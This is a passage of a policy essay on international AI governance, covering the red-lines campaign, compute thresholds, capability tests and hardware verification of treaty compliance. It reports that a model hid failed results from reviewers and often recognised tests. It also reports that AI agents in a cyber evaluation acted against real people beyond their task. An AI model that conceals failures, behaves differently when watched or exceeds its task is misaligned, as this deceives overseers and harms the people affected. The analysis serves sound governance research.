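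The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in preparation for Geneva. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety as the top priority, but governments, alone among the groups, put capacity-building first. Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate and worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

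A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third, though the panel's mandate runs for three years. Several experts who discussed the summer's meetings at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the dialogue had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the dialogue abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem.

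### A deadline for red lines

Most recommendations have no deadline, so their supporters can always say that governments need more time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, is an exception. It urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and called for prohibitions that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

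More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, and by July 2026 more than 300 people and 90 organisations had. Fifteen of the signatories had won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and eleven were former heads of state or ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and several of China's best-known AI scholars also signed. So did Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, which had also signed the Seoul commitments and missed the deadline for a framework.

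With less than four weeks until the campaign's deadline, governments have not made the agreement, and there is no sign that they will soon. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. His deadline is nearly a year after the campaign's, and the framework he asked for is less specific than the agreement.

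The campaigners had argued that red lines were feasible as a minimum that all governments could accept, because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They could point to precedents. The United States and China have agreed in principle that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. These are evidence that governments will state a prohibition, which is easier than accepting its enforcement. But neither has an enforcement mechanism, and governments agreed to both before the campaign began.

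The deadline was also hard to meet because the campaign did not endorse any particular red line, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier for so many different people to sign, but it gave governments no text to accept or reject. And fifteen months is very short for an agreement with enforcement. The EU took longer than that just to ratify a convention it had already signed and mostly complied with.

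Meanwhile, some governments moved in the opposite direction. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on a statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They urged each member to write its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" when governing new technology, though they left room for countries to talk to one another. They repeated the request in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which they endorsed at the same meeting. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press headlined its report *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*.

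The statement is somewhat less hostile to AI safety agreements than the headline implies. Countries exercise their sovereignty when they join treaties, and the ministers accept new regulation for problems that existing rules cannot address, which would seem to include loss of control over an AI system. The choice of subjects is more notable. The ministers cover public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about comparing product-testing data between trading partners. Nothing in the statement indicates that more than two dozen governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley three years earlier.

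### Unwilling or unable?

The recommendations that governments adopted leave every important decision with whoever already had it. Scientists can publish reports, institutes can run tests with permission, and delegates can hold talks. Governments weakened some recommendations that would have moved decisions elsewhere. Each company writes its own thresholds instead of following common ones, and a binding convention lets each state decide how to treat companies. Compute caps, an international laboratory and a halt would shift the most power, and governments have not adopted even weak versions of them.

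Differences in resources and time could explain much of the same pattern. Writing a report is quick and takes few resources, while treaties take years, and the whole record covers only three. These refusals therefore don't show what governments are able to do, because for the most part governments have not tried.

A few cases help to separate unwillingness from inability. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best practice found in any rival's framework, criterion by criterion, would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. At least one company has already put each of these practices in writing, so most of the gap looks like unwillingness. The gap is widest for governance, such as giving a senior executive responsibility for risk, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. For analysing risk, the combined best practices would score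 only 39%. The researchers suggest that companies can copy good governance from older industries, whereas nobody has yet fully worked out how to analyse the risks of frontier AI. The low score for risk analysis therefore looks more like inability, which may partly explain why the 27 governments in Seoul never produced their thresholds.

Governments can also move fast when a project suits them. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI and economic opportunity. These are light commitments, and some Brookings experts called the Chinese organisation an exercise in optics. Such agreements do not prove that the same governments could negotiate a compute cap in a year.

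Tanner and colleagues report that several of America's partners wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government put a hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The same administration had recently disclaimed any mandatory licensing. It evidently can restrain a frontier developer, at least for a time and for one model, so its general refusal to do so looks much more like a choice than an inability.

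Almost all the computing power for large AI training runs is in two countries. Most other governments, such as Norway's or Kenya's, could agree to every red line without affecting a single large run, so their inaction is poor evidence that they are either unwilling or unable to limit AI development.

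## Can the rules say precisely what is forbidden?

A government can enforce a limit on AI only if its officials can tell which models break it. People who draft such limits define a forbidden model by how much compute goes into it, what it can do, or whether its developer can prove it safe. Officials can measure compute fairly well, but it does not indicate well how dangerous a model is. Capabilities and safety are closer to what people worry about but far harder to measure.

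### Compute thresholds

Compute is a convenient stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can estimate a model's capabilities that early. MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the prediction of capabilities a "fun guessing game".

Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, which helps explain why the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. Scher and colleagues admit this, and chose low numbers because they think a threshold that is too high could be disastrous. Scholefield and colleagues list four other proposals. Chips and days give a better sense of how strict each one is. If an H100 can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that speed, then:

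$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4}$$

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who proposed it | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 1.8 days | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI draft (permission needed) | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Tolga Bilge | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Robert Trager and colleagues; MIRI draft (ban) | 5 years | 29 days |
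| 10<sup>25</sup> | PauseAI, a campaign group | 50 years | 9.5 months |

(Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, which fit a chip that runs at full speed.)

Under the lowest threshold, a single H100 chip, which costs about $30,000, would reach the limit in 29 days, so regulators would have to deal with universities and small firms as well as the big laboratories. Under the highest threshold, a company could run 1,000 chips for nine months before the rule applied.

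The thresholds also have different consequences. Above Bilge's threshold, only a joint international laboratory could train models, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for an international consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of numbers, so officials would still have to judge how risky a model is, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

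### How thresholds go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a ninth as much after two years, and sixteen chips could train it in about 200 days instead of five years. Clusters of that size, which the MIRI draft does not require to be declared, would no longer be too slow to matter.

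The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and published estimates disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study that found efficiency improving two- to sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain at about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, or 2.25-fold a year. The newest estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is a median reduction in compute of about tenfold a year, based on models that matched earlier ones with less compute.

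| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years to match an old 10<sup>24</sup> run | Time on 16 chips | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 452 days | 6.6 |
| 2.25× | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 357 days | 5.7 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 201 days | 4.2 |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 50 days | 2.6 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 18 days | 2.0 |

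The last column matters most for the MIRI draft, which requires no permission for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, someone using 16 chips to copy a forbidden model after two years would still need approval. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do it in 18 days without approval.

The tenfold figure is also the least certain. *Rosetta Stone* had little data and calls this way of estimating progress quite unreliable. Its individual results range from twofold to 400-fold a year, and at 400-fold, 16 chips would need only 16 minutes. Threefold seems a sensible middle guess, but treaty designers should check that their treaty would still work at tenfold.

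Small clusters may benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that gains from better methods depend on scale. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, while hardware improved 32-fold. This is only slightly reassuring, because 16 chips can do a million times that much computing in 18 days.

A threshold on training compute also misses improvements made after training. Developers can train a finished model further, write better prompts for it or connect it to other software, and MIRI warned in 2024 that the effects are hard to predict. Many models also perform better when they use more compute on each question, so the same model could be harmless when run on a small budget and dangerous when run on a large one. To address this risk, governments would have to track how much compute customers use for as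 long as the model exists.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and models become more efficient. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and would be about 3,000 times higher by 2030 if that continued. A threshold that covers only the frontier today would soon cover many ordinary models, and it would miss models that reached the same abilities with less compute.

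### What it would cost to keep up

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Miotti and Wasil want a yearly review, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, think regulators may need to act as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the threshold will be too high by a factor of 3 just before a yearly review, but only by a factor of 1.2 just before a two-monthly one. If it falls tenfold a year, those factors are 10 and 1.5.

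Rival states could hardly renegotiate a treaty six times a year, so they would have to let a smaller body change the number. The EU AI Act already leaves such revisions to the EU's AI Office, and the 2023 US executive order left them to the commerce secretary. But in both cases the power went to the government's own officials, and Washington and Beijing would find it harder to let an international body outlaw what their companies are doing. Developers would also struggle to plan, because a training run that was legal when it began could become illegal before it finished.

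Lowering the compute threshold also makes the rule harder to enforce. If the threshold fell from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, inspectors would be looking for 16 chips that run for 18 days instead of 1,000 chips that run for a month.

Regulators could instead combine compute with other criteria, but most of these are less well defined than compute. Heim and Koessler consider a model's design hard to quantify, and say there is no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is easy to count but tends to rise with compute, so it adds little. PauseAI would include models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but concedes that this may be hard to enforce. Each extra criterion also gives developers and rival governments another definition to dispute.

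The conditional treaty's use of both a compute threshold and tests is more workable. Regulators would still miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold, and they would need tests that can determine whether a model is dangerous.

The MIRI draft's limits on research would address the cause of the problem, but officials would have to define which research is dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which is behind most current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

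If future progress is equally concentrated, officials would need to stop only a few discoveries, but they would have to recognise them first. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate languages, and an official who sorted research into dangerous and harmless could easily have let it through. Scheduled revisions could also come too late, because a threshold might work well for years and then become badly wrong within months.

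### Red lines

A red line on a capability or behaviour forbids the dangerous thing itself, so more efficient training doesn't weaken it. But many suggested red lines are too broad to apply as rules. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities that includes deception, persuasion, cyberattacks and self-proliferation (an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself). A ban on persuasion would cover every chatbot unless it specified what kind or degree of persuasion is forbidden. To apply a ban, an inspector needs to know which version of a model to test, what tasks to set, what tools and how much time to allow, and what result counts as a violation.

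For example, states might agree that no company may release a model able to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute has built something close to the test they would need. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a mock company network whose designers reviewed its security and built in no deliberate weaknesses. A model has to find and exploit a route by itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

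That looks like a clear line between models that can do it and one that can't. The states would still have a lot to settle:

- Should the rule apply to a model with its safeguards on or off? The institute turned them off, so its results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A thief who stole the model might be able to remove them, however, which is a reason to test without them.
- How many successes break the rule? A real attacker needs only one, but a regulator may want several to rule out luck. If the rule required 12 out of 12, GPT-6 Astra would have passed inspection because of an equipment fault.
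- How much computing may the model use during the test? A low limit could make a dangerous model look safe.
- When must the test happen? The institute published its results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even when a test is precise, people can disagree about what its result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that lacks a dangerous skill in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that shows the skill is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests that researchers decide what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, then work backwards from there. One example would be a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts with the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would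 be more convincing than a quiz, but it would be slower and raise safety problems of its own.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, is harder to define. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect and two other groups published the *Statement on RSI 2026*, which urged governments to limit RSI. To do that, governments would need to distinguish it from routine AI development. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, addresses this problem.

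Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A treaty could cap that share, but the limit would depend on what counts as "led". A company could stay under it by having an employee approve each of the AI's decisions without really checking them.

### Proof of safety before release

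Miotti and Wasil want to avoid such arguments by making developers produce adequate evidence that a model is safe before they can release it. This is difficult because tests, though good at finding faults, are bad at showing that none remain.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, gives a good example of what testing can do. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One early version, which lacked the separate filters OpenAI puts around the model, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

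The testers found a real weakness and OpenAI fixed it, which is a good result for less than three weeks' work but far from a proof of safety. The team covered one kind of danger, and OpenAI changed the release candidates during the assessment, so any certificate would have had to specify which version it covered. Britain's institute has a similar record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Each discovery is useful, but the number found doesn't show how many are left.

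More testing may not close the gap, because small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Institutes in different countries also use different methods. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard between the British and American institutes. Governments could in principle agree on one. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure safety.

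A more serious problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Faisal reports that when Britain's institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. It also hid failed results from reviewers. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control, because models will seem well behaved whenever they think someone is watching. That is probably too strong, since the institute caught the model hiding its failures. But a good result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test.

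Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could not resume most work until around the start of October. If companies had needed those evaluations to release a model, they would have had to wait, or the government would have had to waive its rule.

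### The institute's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's director and research director wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) states that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal quotes them as adding that there is no reliable evidence that current safety and security techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

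They also warned that companies could increasingly hand AI development to AI systems while people became less able to monitor those systems. They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

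The institute had already said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and its leaders went further in the letter. If the tests were the only problem, a developer might build a safe model and be unable to prove it. But if nobody knows how to make a model reliably follow its developers' intentions, better tests would mostly make its failure to do so clearer. A treaty that required proof of reliable control before release would therefore stop every new frontier model for now. Some campaigners would welcome a halt, but governments should know that they would be agreeing to one.

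The rules could require less than proof, such as a safety case, but somebody would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster. Engineers can do this for a nuclear reactor partly because they understand its parts and have records of how often those parts fail, but they have no such understanding or records for a new frontier model.

Burnham's proposal has the same difficulty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Under the first of Burnham's four guardrails, AI would do only what humans instruct and would allow people to intervene. No current developer could guarantee compliance with a literal reading of this, because according to the letter the necessary methods don't exist, but almost any developer could claim to comply with a loose one. The institute plans to publish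 details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting on 14 and 15 December, which may make the principle specific enough for an inspector to check.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think that governments should stop looking for guarantees in the technology. After several years of building a system of AI agents that estimates what companies are worth, they consider such guarantees practically impossible. They want legislation and company monitoring to focus on how people use AI and what harm results. Such rules would be much easier to write, because courts already know how to deal with fraud or a break-in, whichever software the culprit used.

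But such rules apply only once somebody is using the model, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging during development. The agents that acted against real people in the institute's own evaluation were not serving a customer. A rule on use could cover them only if it also covered what developers and testers do with models before release, and its drafters would then again have to define which experiments are too dangerous to run.

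## Could countries check that others comply?

Rival governments could already verify some limits on AI if they let each other's inspectors into their data centres, but they could not yet do so reliably from a distance or without exposing secrets. If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, each would want to know that the other had described its declared runs accurately and had not hidden any.

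To check compliance, countries would have to list their chips and data centres, confirm the lists, inspect the sites, check what the chips are doing, and search for unlisted chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated dozens of methods for doing this. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Their time estimates cover design and installation.

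| Step | Method | Readiness | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Register chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | A cheat can leave chips out |
| Confirm | Inspect and monitor chip factories | High | Under 1 year | Misses chips already sold |
| Confirm | Study satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Small sites look like other buildings |
| Inspect | Count chips at declared sites | High | Under 1 year | Lets foreign inspectors in |
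| Inspect | Make chips report their location | High | 2–4 years | A state might fake the reports |
| Check use | Limit data flow between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | New training methods need less data flow |
| Check use | Repeat samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Check use | Attach secure monitoring processors | Medium | 2–5 years | Needs new, tamper-proof hardware in bulk |
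| Search | Use spies, interviews and whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year | Depends on someone who knows and talks |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has made an effort like that on AI verification, so most of the estimated waits have barely started. They think countries could probably verify many agreements soon, even though they say the vast majority of methods need years of research. This is possible because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for the missing technology.

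### Listing the chips and confirming the list

The supply chain is the best independent check on a country's list of AI chips, because few companies can make them. Governments would mainly have to watch TSMC, the three firms that make fast memory for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. They could then compare factory output with sales and with the chips on each list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would be enough to track new chips today. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

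Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used public information to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located the sites of just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

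Satellite images can help find data centres, mainly because large ones need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and releases the heat through cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres from above, it found every site over 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 chips is based on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

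Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centres use nearly constant power day and night, unlike most buildings, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres using more than 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The records also belong to power companies in the country under inspection, which may not hand them over.

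### Inspecting sites and checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, match them to the list and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. They could also monitor everything that goes in or out, as inspectors did under nuclear arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under two years.

Chips could instead report their own location, which would require fewer visits. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time its reply, since a fast reply can only come from nearby. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart suspect that current chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

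Inspectors who know where a chip is may still not know what it is doing, because the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions. The surest proof that a chip is not training anything is that it has no power. Inspectors can confirm this easily, but a shutdown would be very expensive for the owner, so researchers have looked for checks that let permitted work continue.

One fairly simple method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly share updates to the model, whereas a group of about 128 can answer users' questions while exchanging little data with other chips. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if governments need to act soon. However, researchers keep finding ways to train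 models with less communication, and a strict limit could block legitimate work with images or video.

Inspectors could also rerun small parts of a training run to see whether the results match. The operator would have to record its runs in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The checks would need much less computing power than the original run, but they would require a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a data centre could take one to six years to build.

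Alternatively, engineers could put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record the chip's activity or restrict which other chips it exchanges data with. Each country would need to be confident that the other had not built a secret weakness into the device. Measuring only power use would be much easier, but a state could readily afford to disguise training as something else.

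*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. (The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists a similar mix.) Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. The human layers need relatively little preparation. States could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems, such as how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

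Six layers of checks give less protection than they seem to if the same deception can defeat several of them. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But whistleblowing, interviews and spying all rely on somebody who knows about the violation to reveal it. A small, loyal team might defeat all three at once, in which case using all three would catch few more violations than using one.

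The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it suits a rule about training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but not the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips.

### Prototypes and costs in 2026

The most complete recent design for checking chips without exposing secrets comes from MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres:

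1. A device on the network cables copies the data that passes between machines.
2. The device turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching records.
4. A sealed facility at the site repeats the computation and gives the inspectors only an answer that both countries agreed on in advance, such as whether the work used a permitted model.

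Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can make its own devices and compare the results, while guards and cameras protect the equipment. A related conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), covers how to capture the evidence.

Random checks can be powerful because a cheat has to escape every one of them. If inspectors check a fraction *p* of all tasks and a cheat runs *n* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is:

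$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If inspectors check one task in 1,000 at random and a country runs 5,000 forbidden tasks, they have over a 99% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the monitoring devices record every task and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden one.

Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, checks deter cheating only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but governments decide the penalty. A country that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any penalty, even if it was nearly certain to be caught.

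False alarms are another difficulty. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of tasks a day, so if harmless faults spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would have several suspicious results to explain every day. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated each one as cheating, but if they usually blamed the equipment, a cheat could use the same excuse. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, but has not yet worked out the procedure and asks other experts for help.

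Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For 100,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, those cost limits would be $300 million and $30 million. These are design goals, and nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet them. Scher and Thiergart thought there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors for them could take up to a couple of years. The number of chips has grown since they wrote.

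Engineers have published measurements for at least one component of such checks. An operator could keep the results of forbidden work in a machine's memory between inspections, so inspectors may want proof that the memory is empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to get this proof by filling the memory with numbers that the inspector can calculate, then asking for random samples back. A machine that returns them quickly enough has almost no room for anything else. Based on tests with a small computer and Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's larger GB200 systems would take more than 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow. Without disks, it would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore use more than a seventh of the machine's working time with disks, but less than half a percent without them. Data centres might have to keep their disks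 outside the monitored machines.

Larger trials are under way. Amodo Design is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that copies network data and repeats samples of the work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team of mock attackers, who will publish both failures and successes. Almost everything known about these methods comes from people who want them to work, so Lucid's trial should be the most informative so far.

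Governments could speed up research on verification without much political difficulty, since it commits nobody to a treaty. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, recommends that the US government and industry set up shared test sites, prizes and one fully verifiable data centre. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop verification tools.

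### Searching for undeclared chips

None of this equipment helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements and conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. The proposals mostly focus on chips that inspectors have already found.

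Governments can probably find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end of that range. By the same calculation as for the thresholds, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month. A search that took longer would find the data centre only after the model had been trained.

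People may reveal violations that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips. If several of them suddenly left their jobs and stopped publishing, an intelligence agency might notice. Inspectors could interview other experts, and governments could protect and reward employees who report violations. But whistleblowers are probably a weaker check on a government than on a company, because a government can treat disclosure as espionage.

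A ban on research would depend even more on such methods, since researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such a ban, including finding secret projects and monitoring organisations that do high-risk work. It ranks them by weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as loss of privacy. The ranking is informal, so it is better evidence of what governments might try than of what would work.

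### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

Better detection might still not produce an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a model of why arms control is rare, in which access that lets one country confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The central condition can be written simply:

$$\text{access that is enough for the inspector} \le \text{access that the inspected country can tolerate}$$

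Suppose inspectors' access to data centres is rated from 0 to 10. If the United States needs level 6 to be confident that China is complying, but China will tolerate only level 4, there is no deal, even if both countries want the limit. A deal also requires the United States to give Chinese inspectors as much access to American data centres as China needs.

How easily countries can check compliance depends on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so countries can count them from outside. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look inside, where they may also see a company's legitimate secrets. Large AI data centres are in between, because they are easy to see but the same building may hold commercial models and military work.

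Daley argues that verification problems make one another worse in AI. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI can speed up the cycle, because a system that is good at detecting a forbidden training run may also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule or weaknesses from the same data. On the invented scale, a better tool might let the United States accept level 3 instead of 6, but if each visit now reveals more, China might tolerate only level 2.

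He also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that politicians, not experts, must decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. Experts can estimate the chance that a hidden run would escape notice, but opponents of an AI agreement can always imagine another way to cheat. Politicians faced the same kind of choice in the failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban.

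Cankaya's design is a good test of this argument because it would give inspectors more evidence of compliance but little other information. It is also meant to let the inspected country see exactly what leaves the building, and Daley wants verification systems to do both. If the design worked, each side could accept more checks without giving the other more access, and the gap would narrow. Progress in verification therefore doesn't have to reinforce Daley's cycle. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes another approach, which would extend security features in today's chips to a whole data centre.

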